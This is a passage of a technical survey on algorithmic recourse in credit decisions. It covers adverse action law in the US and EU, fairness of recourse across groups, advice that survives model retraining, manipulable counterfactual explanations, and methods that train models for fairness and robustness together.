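Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions, because the lender imagines one way of changing a feature and the applicant finds another. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a model encourages gaming. A developer calculates how difficult recourse is twice, first allowing changes only to features that cause creditworthiness, such as income, and then also to features that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. If recourse is much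 easier in the second calculation, applicants can get a loan more easily by manipulating features than by improving their creditworthiness.

Adversarial training can conflict with recourse, because the features that are easiest to manipulate, such as card balances, are often the ones an honest applicant would try to improve. Verification is a better defence where it is practical. A lender that asks for six months of bank statements can tell lasting savings from borrowed money and still reward the savings.

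### What lenders must explain by law

US law gives applicants who are refused credit a right to reasons, but not to recourse. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short.

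One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, and to report the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people average 3.5 in both income and savings, which gives them 7 points for income and 3.5 for savings. The applicant has 6 points for income and 2 for savings. Her notice would list savings first, since she is 1.5 points short there and only 1 point short on income. But she needs either 1.0 more income or 2.0 more savings to be approved, so raising income is easier if a unit of each is equally hard to gain.

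Barocas and colleagues attribute this difference to the purposes of the two kinds of explanation. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against a person, and knowing them helps that person judge whether the decision was justified. Counterfactual explanations point to whatever is easiest to change, so they might conceal that a decision rested largely on something like race. An applicant needs principal reasons to contest a refusal and a counterfactual explanation to reapply, and a notice could contain both.

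The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders using complex models could not rely on a standard checklist of reasons if those reasons were inaccurate. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew this circular, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden of compliance. The circulars were not binding, and the official commentary still requires accurate reasons, so the withdrawal probably affects enforcement more than what the rule requires. The bureau also amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list notices among the main changes.

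Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This should help people whose records are wrong, but it does not tell people with accurate records what to change to get a different decision.

In the EU, the leading case concerns a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to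 an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR's wording did not amount to a binding right to one.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that handing over the algorithm is not enough and that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the purpose is to let people understand and challenge a decision. The press release does not address whether the customer could make that change, or whether she would get the contract if she did. On that wording, a company might comply by telling a 25-year-old that she would have passed at 35.

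Companies may object that detailed explanations reveal trade secrets, and for simple models the worry is justified. If the lender tells the applicant that either 1.0 more income or 2.0 more savings would have been enough, and she knows that its rule is a weighted sum of the two, she can work out the whole rule. The CJEU requires companies to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

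## Whether recourse is fair and whether it lasts

A lender can give every refused applicant correct advice and still treat groups unequally, if following the advice takes members of one group far more effort. The advice can also go out of date while applicants are following it, because lenders retrain their models and applicants' lives change.

### Equal approval rates, unequal effort

The lender in the earlier example approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 10, in units of $10,000. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants in each group, so demographic parity holds. In group A, all 40 refused applicants score 9. In group B, 20 of the refused applicants score 9 and the other 20 score 5. If applicants can raise only their income, everyone refused in group A needs another $5,000 a year. In group B, half of those refused need $5,000 and half need $25,000, an average of $15,000.

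Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, treat such a gap as a kind of unfairness in its own right. They define the cost of recourse r(x) as the distance from a refused person's features x to the nearest approved point, and require that

|average r(x) among the refused in A − average r(x) among the refused in B| ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε. They build this requirement into the model's training. Giving members of A harder advice would not be enough, because they could ignore it and take the easier route.

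On four datasets, the main method reduced the gap on new records by 0 to 55% and lowered accuracy by at most 1%. The gap on the training records fell by 51 to 100%, so much of the improvement did not carry over to new people. A version for models whose formula is unknown sometimes lowered accuracy by about 7%.

Some people object that equalizing recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged groups. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the original standard was right. That is a good answer when there is evidence of label bias, but a weaker one when the records are sound.

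A bigger problem is that the measure averages only over the people the lender refuses. Suppose the lender lowers the requirement for B from 10 to 9. Of the 40 people in B who were refused before, 20 now get loans and the other 20 need $20,000 instead of $25,000. All 40 are better off, yet B's average cost of recourse rises from $15,000 to $20,000, and the gap between the groups grows. Anyone using this measure should look at approval rates too.

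von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, compare groups by the cost of the cheapest successful action in a causal model instead of by distance. They also propose an individual definition, modelled on counterfactual fairness. If v is a person and v′ is the same person had she belonged to the other group, recourse is individually fair when

r(v) = r(v′) for everyone.

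Fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse. In one example, two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. The lender approves everyone with an above-average income. These are exactly the people who deserve approval, so it makes no mistakes, and it approves half of each group. The rule also satisfies counterfactual fairness, because changing an applicant's group doubles or halves her distance from the average without moving her across it. But refused applicants in the more varied group need, on average, twice as large a raise to be approved.

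A lender can make recourse individually fair by using only features that group membership does not affect, as long as the actions open to people and the effort they take do not depend on group membership either. That condition fails if, for example, employers discriminate. The method also discards a lot of information, and in simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues it lowered accuracy from about 90% to between 58% and 67%.

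They also looked for unfair recourse in the Adult income data, using 80 people with unfavourable predictions. The largest individual gap was for an older woman without US nationality who worked 25 hours a week. The smallest change that would get her a favourable prediction was working 92 hours a week, which measured 67 units. Had she been a man with US nationality, it would have been getting a professional degree, which measured 5.5. These measurements are hard to take seriously, because they count each extra hour of work per week as one unit and a professional degree as about six. The difference in the kind of advice is more informative. The advice included working 92 hours a week for all four versions of her without US nationality, but was to get a professional degree for three of the four with it.

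### Changing incomes instead of the model

In the example with unequal spreads of income, a model gives both groups equal recourse only if it approves everyone or nobody. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore suggest changing people's circumstances instead of the model, for instance with a subsidy.

Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Refused applicants then fall short by 0.8 on average in the first group and 1.6 in the second. The government pays 1.5 to everyone in the second group whose income is more than 1.5 below the average, which is about 23% of the group. The payment does not lift anyone over the cutoff, but it reduces the group's average shortfall to about 0.9 and removes 85% of the gap between the groups.

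The case for this approach is that the model was right about everyone, so changing it would make the lender pay for income inequality it did not create. Higher incomes would also help the recipients with other lenders and landlords. But a lender cannot introduce a subsidy, and applicants who have been refused cannot wait until one exists. Also, under this scheme someone with a shortfall of 1.6 ends up only 0.1 short, while someone with a shortfall of 1.4 gets nothing. A payment that tapered off would avoid this.

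### Why minimal advice is fragile

Changing the model to make recourse fairer can invalidate advice that people are already following. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated repeated use of Gupta and colleagues' method. In one run, people initially had to increase one feature to get a favourable decision, but fifteen steps later they had to decrease both features.

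Much smaller changes can also cause trouble. For the earlier applicant who scored 8, the smallest change that leads to approval, 0.8 more income and 0.4 more savings, raises her score to exactly 10. If the lender retrains its model in the meantime and the required score rises to 10.5, it will refuse her even though she did exactly what it advised. She would have needed 1.0 more income and 0.5 more savings, a 25% larger change, to be approved under the new requirement. The extra distance is the same for everyone, but it doubles the change needed by someone who scores 9.5 and adds only 10% for someone who scores 5.

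In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, the advice that takes the least effort to follow is always fragile. The main conditions are that larger changes take more effort and that people can stop partway. If the advice took someone past the approval threshold, she could stop sooner and save effort, so the least-effort advice must end exactly at the threshold. Any setback, however small, then leaves her short of approval. In experiments on five datasets, changes of between about a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate the advice.

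### Planning for a new model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method called ROAR that looks for advice that will survive retraining. Let w be the model's weights and Δ the set of changes to them that the developer wants to guard against. ROAR looks for the new features x″ that solve

min over x″ of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f with weights w + δ, at x″) + λ·c(x, x″) ],

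where L is large if the changed model would refuse the person, c is the cost of moving from x to x″, and λ sets how much cost matters. The procedure resembles adversarial training, but the worst case is a change to the model instead of the input.

1. Start from the applicant's current features.
2. Find the change to the weights, within the limit, that makes approval least likely.
3. Move the features a small step towards approval by that changed model, taking the cost into account.
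4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving.

If retraining could lower each weight in the example by up to 0.1, the applicant must satisfy 1.9 × income + 0.9 × savings ≥ 10. The smallest change that meets this condition is about 1.07 more income and 0.51 more savings, which is 33% larger than the change the minimal advice recommends.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR by computing advice from one model and checking whether it still worked on another model trained on different data. The table shows how much of the advice still worked with a simple statistical model, with the average cost in brackets. The older methods come from Wachter and colleagues and from Ustun and colleagues.

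| Difference in the data | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected coding errors, German credit | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Different period, small-business loans in California | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Different school, Portuguese students | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

The older methods did badly even when the only change was that someone had corrected errors in the data. ROAR's advice lasted much better, but following it took about three times as much effort in that test. In the test on business loans, following it took slightly less effort than following Wachter and colleagues' advice and twice as much as following Ustun and colleagues'.

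ROAR is less dependable for neural networks, because it replaces the network with a linear approximation. In the German credit test, only 78% of its advice worked even on the original network.

We know less about how much extra effort ROAR requires than about how well its advice lasts. Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra effort, but at 95% confidence one term of that limit is larger than the greatest possible distance between any two people, so the limit is not very reassuring. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which proposes a competing method, found that ROAR's advice could be up to 30 times further from a person's starting point than the advice from its own method. For a neural network, ROAR's average distance could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset. *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the original experiments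 and got within 15% of the published figure for 36 of 72 measurements. The share of advice that remained valid was generally close to the published figure, but one of the two measures of effort often differed.

Newer methods vary the set of models under which the advice has to work. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) describes one that covers a set of models with similar accuracy, which would help when a lender replaces its model with an equally accurate one. With any of these sets, applicants have to do more to protect against model changes that may never happen. A lender could limit this extra effort by checking how far its model's weights moved in past retrainings and guarding against changes of about that size.

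### Planning for changes in the applicant's life

The applicant's circumstances may also change while the model stays the same. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues imagine a bank that promises someone a loan if she increases her savings by a certain amount. By the time she has done so, her employer has cut her hours, and the model still predicts she will default. To allow for such events, they require the advice to work for everyone in a set of people similar to the applicant, including versions of her in slightly worse circumstances.

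For a linear model and linear causal equations, this is the same as finding ordinary recourse with a higher requirement. If income and savings do not affect each other, guarding the applicant against any change of up to ε, measured as straight-line distance, raises her requirement from 10 to 10 + √5·ε. An ε of 0.22, or about $2,200, gives 10.5, the same margin as before. If each unit of lost income also reduces savings by half a unit, the requirement with the same ε becomes 10.6.

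In experiments with linear models, this method's advice withstood every change it was designed for and required hardly any unnecessary effort. With neural networks, some of the advice failed when the changes were large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also prove that robust recourse may not exist for anyone, even when everyone has ordinary recourse. This can happen if every approved applicant is close to rejection, for instance because the model approves only a narrow range of incomes.

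### Advice that secretly favours one group

Even an honest lender can give nearly identical applicants very different advice. Suppose a lender approves loans of up to two years and loans of six years or more, but nothing in between. It would advise someone who asks for slightly less than four years to shorten the loan, and someone who asks for slightly more to lengthen it. If the advice changed gradually from one to the other, the lender would tell someone in the middle to change nothing, and then refuse them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports more generally that counterfactual explanations cannot both vary smoothly with the input and always lead to recourse.

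The jump is harmless here because the two options take equal effort at the point where the advice switches. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest lender could exploit more harmful jumps. Many programs search for recourse by moving in small steps from the applicant's features towards approval, which can lead to an option that takes a lot of effort and miss an easier one nearby. Slack and colleagues built models for which the usual search finds options that take similar effort for both groups, so an auditor sees nothing wrong. But if the lender slightly alters the features of people in the favoured group before searching, for instance by changing a man's age by half a year, the search finds much easier options for them.

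They tested this with four search methods on German credit data and on data about violent crime in American communities. The alteration made the change needed for recourse between 1.8 and 20 times smaller for the favoured group. In the most extreme case, the average change needed was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others, but the alteration reduced it to 1.8 for the others. The manipulated models were at most about 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model, so their accuracy would not reveal the manipulation.

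Slack and colleagues suggest three defences. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the largest advantage to a factor of 1.2, though accuracy was 75% instead of 81%. Smaller models were harder to manipulate, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Searching over fewer features also helped, with little loss of accuracy.

An auditor can avoid the problem if the model is simple enough for an exact search, such as Ustun and colleagues' integer program, because that search cannot miss the easiest option. For other models, auditors should run their own search and also examine the advice that the lender sent to applicants. The manipulation benefits the favoured group only if the lender gives that group different advice, and auditors would see the difference in the advice it sent.

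### When robustness makes recourse fair

Robust advice does not by itself make recourse fairer. Suppose belonging to group B has lowered our applicant's income by 0.5. In group A she would have scored 9 instead of 8, so she would have needed to move only half as far. Raising the requirement to 10.5 adds the same distance in both cases, so the difference stays the same.

Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, get a different result by changing which people count as similar. They set the distance between protected groups to zero, so the set of people similar to the applicant includes her counterfactual twin, the person she would have been in the other group. Robust advice must then work for both of them, and for everyone close to either. Since the applicant and her twin now have the same set, the cost of recourse is the same for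 both. As the margin for other changes shrinks to zero, this cost approaches

max over groups a of r(v_a),

where v_a is the version of the person who belongs to group a.

Both twins therefore have to move as far as the worse-off twin would. In the example, the applicant in B still has to move 0.89, while her twin in A now has to move 0.89 instead of 0.45, which is levelling down. Equalising the distances this way may not work in practice because, as Gupta and colleagues pointed out, someone in A who scores 9 can ignore the advice and get the loan by gaining one point instead of two.

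The proof of the formula also needs strong assumptions: the model and the causal equations must be linear, people must be able to change every feature except the protected trait, and the margin must be small. The guarantee leaves out the people with the strongest complaint, those whom the lender would refuse in one group and approve in the other. If belonging to B had lowered the applicant's income by 1.0 instead of 0.5, her twin would have scored 10 and got the loan, so the guarantee would not cover her.

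In simulations with several types of model, including nonlinear ones, Ehyaei and colleagues found no difference in the cost of recourse between twins under their definition, but substantial differences under ordinary recourse and ordinary robust recourse. This is expected, since their definition requires advice that works for both twins. The result does not show whether anyone in the disadvantaged group would find it easier to get a loan.

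### Who should pay when the model changes

Robust advice requires applicants to do more now in case the lender later changes its model. The alternative is for the lender to honour its earlier advice, and Upadhyay and colleagues say it is critical that lenders be able to do this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trace the idea of a binding commitment to Wachter and colleagues, among others.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that honouring the advice can hurt both the lender and the applicant. If the applicant whose employer cut her hours gets the loan anyway, the lender may lose money, and she may go bankrupt and find it hard to borrow again. This objection is strong when her own circumstances have become much worse, but weaker when she has done what the lender asked and only the model has changed.

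Suppose the applicant reaches a score of 10, but the requirement has risen to 10.5, and under the new model she has a 48% chance of repaying. If a default costs as much as a good loan earns, honouring the advice costs the lender on average 4% of the profit on one good loan. To protect herself in advance, the applicant would have needed another $2,000 of income and $1,000 of savings, so it seems much better for the lender to pay. If a recession had cut her chance of repaying to 30%, the lender's average loss would be 40% of the profit on a good loan, and she would probably default.

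As a reasonable compromise, the lender could honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year, unless the applicant's other circumstances have worsened or her chance of repaying has fallen far below the cutoff. The lender should state these exceptions when it gives the advice; otherwise it could use them to escape any promise. Lenders might still protect themselves by asking applicants for more in the first place, so a regulator would need to compare the advice with the requirement in force at the time.

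Lenders can also take on part of the burden by choosing models that make robust recourse easier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models to rely less on features that people cannot change and to respond more evenly to small changes in the rest. Many more people then had robust recourse. Accuracy fell by at most 3% on two of the five datasets and did not fall on the others.

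## Training for accuracy, robustness and fairness together

A lender that cares about both robustness and fairness has to compare its options on both, because a model that would perform well in a recession can still approve one group far more often than another, and a rule that treats groups equally can fail when the economy changes.

### Four lending rules in two economies

Suppose the invented lender thinks that next year either nothing will change or a recession will cut the repayment rate among people who score 0.6 from 60% to 40%. The table compares four rules.

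| Rule | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, recession | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone above 0.5 | 75% | 70% | 30 points |
| Approve only people who score 0.8 | 70% | 75% | 40 points |
| Approve 70% of each group | 70% | 69% | none |
| Approve 0.8 in A, and 0.8 or 0.6 in B | 73% | 72% | 10 points |

The usual rule is the most accurate if the economy doesn't change, and the stricter rule is the most accurate in a recession, although it also has the widest gap. Demographic parity is 5 points less accurate than the usual rule in the unchanged economy but only 1 point less accurate in the recession.

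The last rule never falls below 72%, a higher minimum than the other three have, and only demographic parity has a smaller gap. It works because the possible recession makes lending to the middle scorers risky. A cautious lender would approve only some of them, and fairness is a reason to choose those in B. However, the rule has a separate cutoff for each group, which would be illegal for a US lender.

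With no limit on the gap, the lender can guarantee at most 72.5% accuracy in both economies, which it does by approving 250 of the 500 middle scorers. If it picks all 250 from B, the gap is 15 points. A limit of 15 points therefore doesn't reduce the guaranteed accuracy, but it would reduce accuracy by 1.5 points for a lender that was sure nothing would change.

### The joint problem

With θ, L and 𝒬 as in the formula for distributionally robust optimization, the general problem is

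min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of the average of L(x, y; θ) in Q ], subject to gap(θ) ≤ b.

The set 𝒬 could contain different economies or small changes to people's data. The limit b is the largest gap between groups that the developer will accept, under whichever definition of fairness they choose. For the lender, 𝒬 contains two economies, and if b is 10 points, the solution is the fourth rule in the table.

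Training software often minimizes a weighted sum instead:

worst-case loss + λ × (gap − b).

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes unfairness. If the developer fixes λ, they learn the size of the gap only after training. They can instead fix the limit b, and the software then has to adjust λ until the model meets it.

Rivas and Frank (2026) take the second approach in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, combining adversarial training with a limit on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. After each pass through the data, λ rises by the amount the model is over the limit, or falls if the model is under it. A further penalty applies only when the model is over the limit, and its weight doubles if the excess is not shrinking fast enough.

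The test used the Adult income data, with sex as the protected trait. The attack could shift six numerical features, including age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

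| Training | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap in high-income predictions under attack | Same gap among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial, with a parity limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening the gap but barely changed the gap of about 18 points that existed without an attack. The parity limit roughly halved that gap and lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points. The gap narrowed mostly through levelling down. On unaltered data, the share of men predicted to have a high income fell by 6.4 points, while the share of women rose by 1.8.

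The last column shows a side effect of the limit. Among people who earned a high income, the model recognised men more often without the limit and women more often with it. Under attack, Rivas and Frank's tightest limit put women ahead by 22.5 points. The invented lender has the same problem, since good borrowers do better in A under its usual rule and better in B under demographic parity at 70%. A developer who watches only approval rates would miss this reversal.

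The experiment does not show whether training for robustness increases or reduces the accuracy lost by imposing a parity limit, because it did not test a parity limit under ordinary training. Rivas and Frank acknowledge this, and also that three runs on one dataset are too few to say exactly where the reversal happens.

### Fair on average and unfair in the worst case

The limit in the joint problem can apply to the training population alone or to every situation in 𝒬. The stricter version is

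[ max over Q in 𝒬 of gap(θ; Q) ] ≤ b.

In the recession, a rule with demographic parity still meets this limit, but the lender's most accurate rule under equal opportunity may not, because its approval rates for good borrowers differ by about 6 points between groups.

If the lender insists on equal rates in both economies, the rule that achieves this with the highest accuracy today approves all 200 of A's middle scorers but refuses 150 of A's top scorers and 33 of B's middle scorers. Accuracy today falls from 73.5% to 70.2%, and the lender would struggle to explain to those 150 people why applicants with lower scores got loans. Allowing a small gap between the rates avoids this problem. The fourth rule in the first table approves 80% of good borrowers in A and 84% in B today, and 84.8% and 81.8% in a recession, so the gap never exceeds 4 points.

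*From Fragile to Certified* uses this stricter definition, under which a model is fair only if its gap stays within the limit for every population within a given distance of the data.

Small changes to people's data can also turn a fair model into an unfair one. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a model that classifies celebrity photographs by gender. The difference in true positive rates between younger and older people rose from 3 points on the original photographs to 86 after small alterations designed to widen it.

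An attack on fairness raises scores in the favoured group, A, and lowers them in B. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of people who would repay and raises the scores of people who would default. The two attacks move scores in the same direction for people in B who would repay and people in A who would default, who together make up 800 of the lender's 2,000 applicants, and in opposite directions for the other 1,200.

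Attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness overlap, so defending against one gives some protection against the other. Chai and Wang proved bounds that link the two kinds of robustness, though the bounds are useful only if people in one group have close counterparts in the other. They also combined adversarial training against accuracy attacks with standard fairness methods. On four datasets, models trained for fairness alone became much less fair under attack. Models given only adversarial training did better, and those trained with both did best. In a later paper, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) again stressed that existing fairness methods do not guarantee fair predictions once someone makes imperceptible changes to the features.

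### Making the model ignore sensitive changes

Another approach treats unfairness as a lack of robustness. If changing the name on a CV changes a hiring model's score, the model's lack of robustness matters morally. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) uses this idea to enforce a version of individual fairness. Its method, SenSR, needs a list of sensitive directions, which are changes to a person's data that should not affect the decision. The distance d between two people ignores differences along those directions.

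1. Take a batch of past records.
2. For each record x with outcome y, search for the altered record x* that makes L(x*, y; θ) − λ·d(x, x*)² as large as possible. Changes along sensitive directions are free, and λ is the price of any others.
3. If the records have moved further on average than a set allowance, raise λ. If they have moved less, lower it.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered records, keeping the original outcomes.
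5. Repeat with a new batch.

If a lender lists neighbourhood as a sensitive direction, the search can change any applicant's neighbourhood without restriction. A model that relied on neighbourhood would make large errors on the altered records, so training pushes it to rely on other features.

On the Adult data, Yurochkin and colleagues used three sensitive directions: sex, race, and the combination of other features that best predicts sex. To test individual fairness, they made two copies of each person's record, one listed as a husband and one as a wife, and counted how often the model's predictions for the two matched. The gaps in the table are typical differences between groups, in percentage points, in how often the model classified their members correctly.

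| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| Removing the sensitive directions from the data | 82.7% | 86.8% | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that predicts a person's group from the classifier's prediction. It narrowed the gaps between groups but treated husbands and wives less consistently than ordinary training did. SenSR did best on every fairness measure in the table, even though its sensitive directions did not include being a husband or a wife. However, it lost 4 points of balanced accuracy.

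SenSR's results depend heavily on the choice of directions. In a second experiment, a model trained in the ordinary way to rate words as positive or negative gave typically white names better ratings than typically black ones. SenSR almost removed the difference when it learned the directions from a general list of baby names. When it learned them from the exact names used in the test, the difference shrank further, but the model rated a sentence about Italian food and one about Mexican food less equally. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting.

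SenSR protects mainly against the changes on its list. The lender's model could treat every neighbourhood alike and still fail in a recession or approve applicants who overstate their income. The main experiments measured accuracy and fairness, so they do not show how well SenSR protects against other threats.

### Learning from a small set of trusted records

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) deals with poisoned training data. A fairness method may mistake the planted errors for bias and overcorrect. In the paper's example of ten loan applicants, flipping two labels lowers the accuracy of an ordinary rule from 100% to 90%, and that of a rule that satisfies demographic parity from 80% to 60%.

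Their method needs a small set of records known to be correct. It trains three models together.

1. The classifier predicts the outcome for each training record.
2. A fairness model tries to guess each person's group from the prediction.
3. A robustness model tries to tell the training records, with their predictions, apart from the trusted records, with their true outcomes.
4. The training procedure adjusts the classifier to predict well while making the other two models fail.
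5. Once the robustness model is reliable enough, training records that look like trusted ones get more weight.

The classifier minimizes

L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃,

where L₁ is its ordinary prediction loss, L₂ is high when the fairness model can guess people's groups, and L₃ is high when the robustness model can spot the difference from trusted records. Raising λ₁ puts more emphasis on demographic parity, and raising λ₂ puts more on agreement with the trusted set.

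Roh and colleagues poisoned the training data by flipping 10% of the labels, choosing the flips that most reduced accuracy. The table shows results on the Adult dataset. The ratio is the lower of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions divided by the higher, so 1 means parity.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Ratio, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Ratio, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 0.33 | 81.9% | 0.19 |
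| Robust training only | 84.6% | 0.33 | 84.0% | 0.27 |
| Fairness constraint only | 82.6% | 0.83 | 80.1% | 0.74 |
| Robust training, then the fairness constraint | 82.6% | 0.83 | 78.0% | 0.82 |
| FR-Train | 82.4% | 0.83 | 80.9% | 0.85 |

Treating the two problems together gave better accuracy and fairness than treating them one after the other, which restored fairness but lost accuracy. The advantage is doubtful on COMPAS. In the main comparison, FR-Train reached an accuracy of 67.0% on poisoned data with a ratio of 0.85, but over ten runs it averaged 65.3% and 0.83. An older method that only corrects for label bias reached 67.1% and 0.84 without any trusted records.

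The trusted records are also less reliable than their name suggests. Roh and colleagues paid online workers to guess outcomes, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, from each person's features, then averaged up to 11 guesses per person. The averages were about as accurate as a simple statistical model, which was right 66% of the time on COMPAS. If the workers share a prejudice, FR-Train will train the classifier to reproduce it. A lender could get more reliable records by checking a sample of its own.

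### Changes that follow cause and effect

SenSR can change an applicant's sex without changing her income, even if her sex has affected her income. Counterfactual fairness accounts for such effects. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) combines counterfactual fairness with adversarial training.

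For each person, the model should give the same decision to her and to everyone close to her or to one of her counterfactual twins. Closeness depends on differences in background factors, not observed features. For example, if each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings, a small raise and the savings it produces count as one small change, not two.

Searching the whole set for the worst case gave poor accuracy, so they replaced the search with penalties. Their method, CAPIFY, minimizes

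For each person, training minimizes L + μ₁ × (largest loss among her twins) + μ₂ × (how sharply the loss curves near her) + μ₃ × (how steep the loss is near her).

The first penalty promotes counterfactual fairness. The other two promote robustness, since a flat loss means small changes to her data have little effect. The weights μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ set how much each penalty counts.

The table below compares ordinary training with CAPIFY, averaged over 100 runs. "Unfair" is the share of people for whom someone in their set gets a different decision. "Fragile" is the share whose decision a small change could flip with their group held fixed. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the one for CAPIFY.

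| Data | Accuracy | Unfair | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80%, 78% | 21%, 7% | 4%, 5% |
| COMPAS | 68%, 63% | 21%, 6% | 4%, 4% |
| Partly simulated loans | 85%, 70% | 35%, 22% | 23%, 14% |
| Simulation with nonlinear causes | 71%, 45% | 57%, 38% | 41%, 24% |

On the two real datasets, the method made decisions much fairer by this measure but no more robust. On the loan data it improved both, but accuracy fell by 15 points, which most lenders would not accept. In the last row, CAPIFY was right less than half the time. A model that refused everyone would score a perfect 0% on both "unfair" and "fragile", so improvements in those columns mean little when accuracy falls sharply.

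Ehyaei and colleagues prove that any model that fully satisfies their definition is both counterfactually fair and robust to small changes. They acknowledge that training with penalties does not guarantee that a model satisfies the definition. All the fairness figures depend on the causal model being right.

A newer version replaces changes to individuals with changes to the whole population. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, show that for linear causal models and many common loss functions, the worst-case loss has a simple formula:

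average loss of each person's worst twin + δ × (a constant) × (size of the model's response to background factors),

where δ is how far the population may move. The software can then minimize this directly, with no search for the worst case. They also bound the error that comes from estimating the causal model from limited data. On Adult, COMPAS and simulated data, the method reduced the unfair share and was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. The bounds still assume that the causal model has the right general form.

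### When the aims conflict

A fairness constraint can make a model easier to fool. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) attributes this to the decision boundary, which the constraint can move closer to many people, so that smaller changes to the input flip their decisions. The effect appeared in its image experiments with several fairness methods. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* reports experiments on nonlinear models that agree with its theory, and proposes a training method that achieves good trade-offs.

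For example, if small changes can move the invented lender's scores by 0.15, they can change decisions under the usual rule only for B's 300 middle scorers. Demographic parity at 70% requires approving 100 of the 400 people in B who score 0.2, so B's cutoff moves to 0.2 and all 400 are on it. A shared approval rate of 60% avoids this, but the lender can then approve only 600 of A's 700 top scorers, so all 700 are on a cutoff instead.

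For the same lender, a fairness limit can do almost no harm if the threat is a recession but be harmful if the threat is a small change to the input. A recession makes decisions about applicants with middling scores less certain, and a moderate fairness limit mostly changes those same decisions. Small input changes affect decisions about people who score near the cutoff, wherever it is, and exact parity puts the cutoff where many people score.

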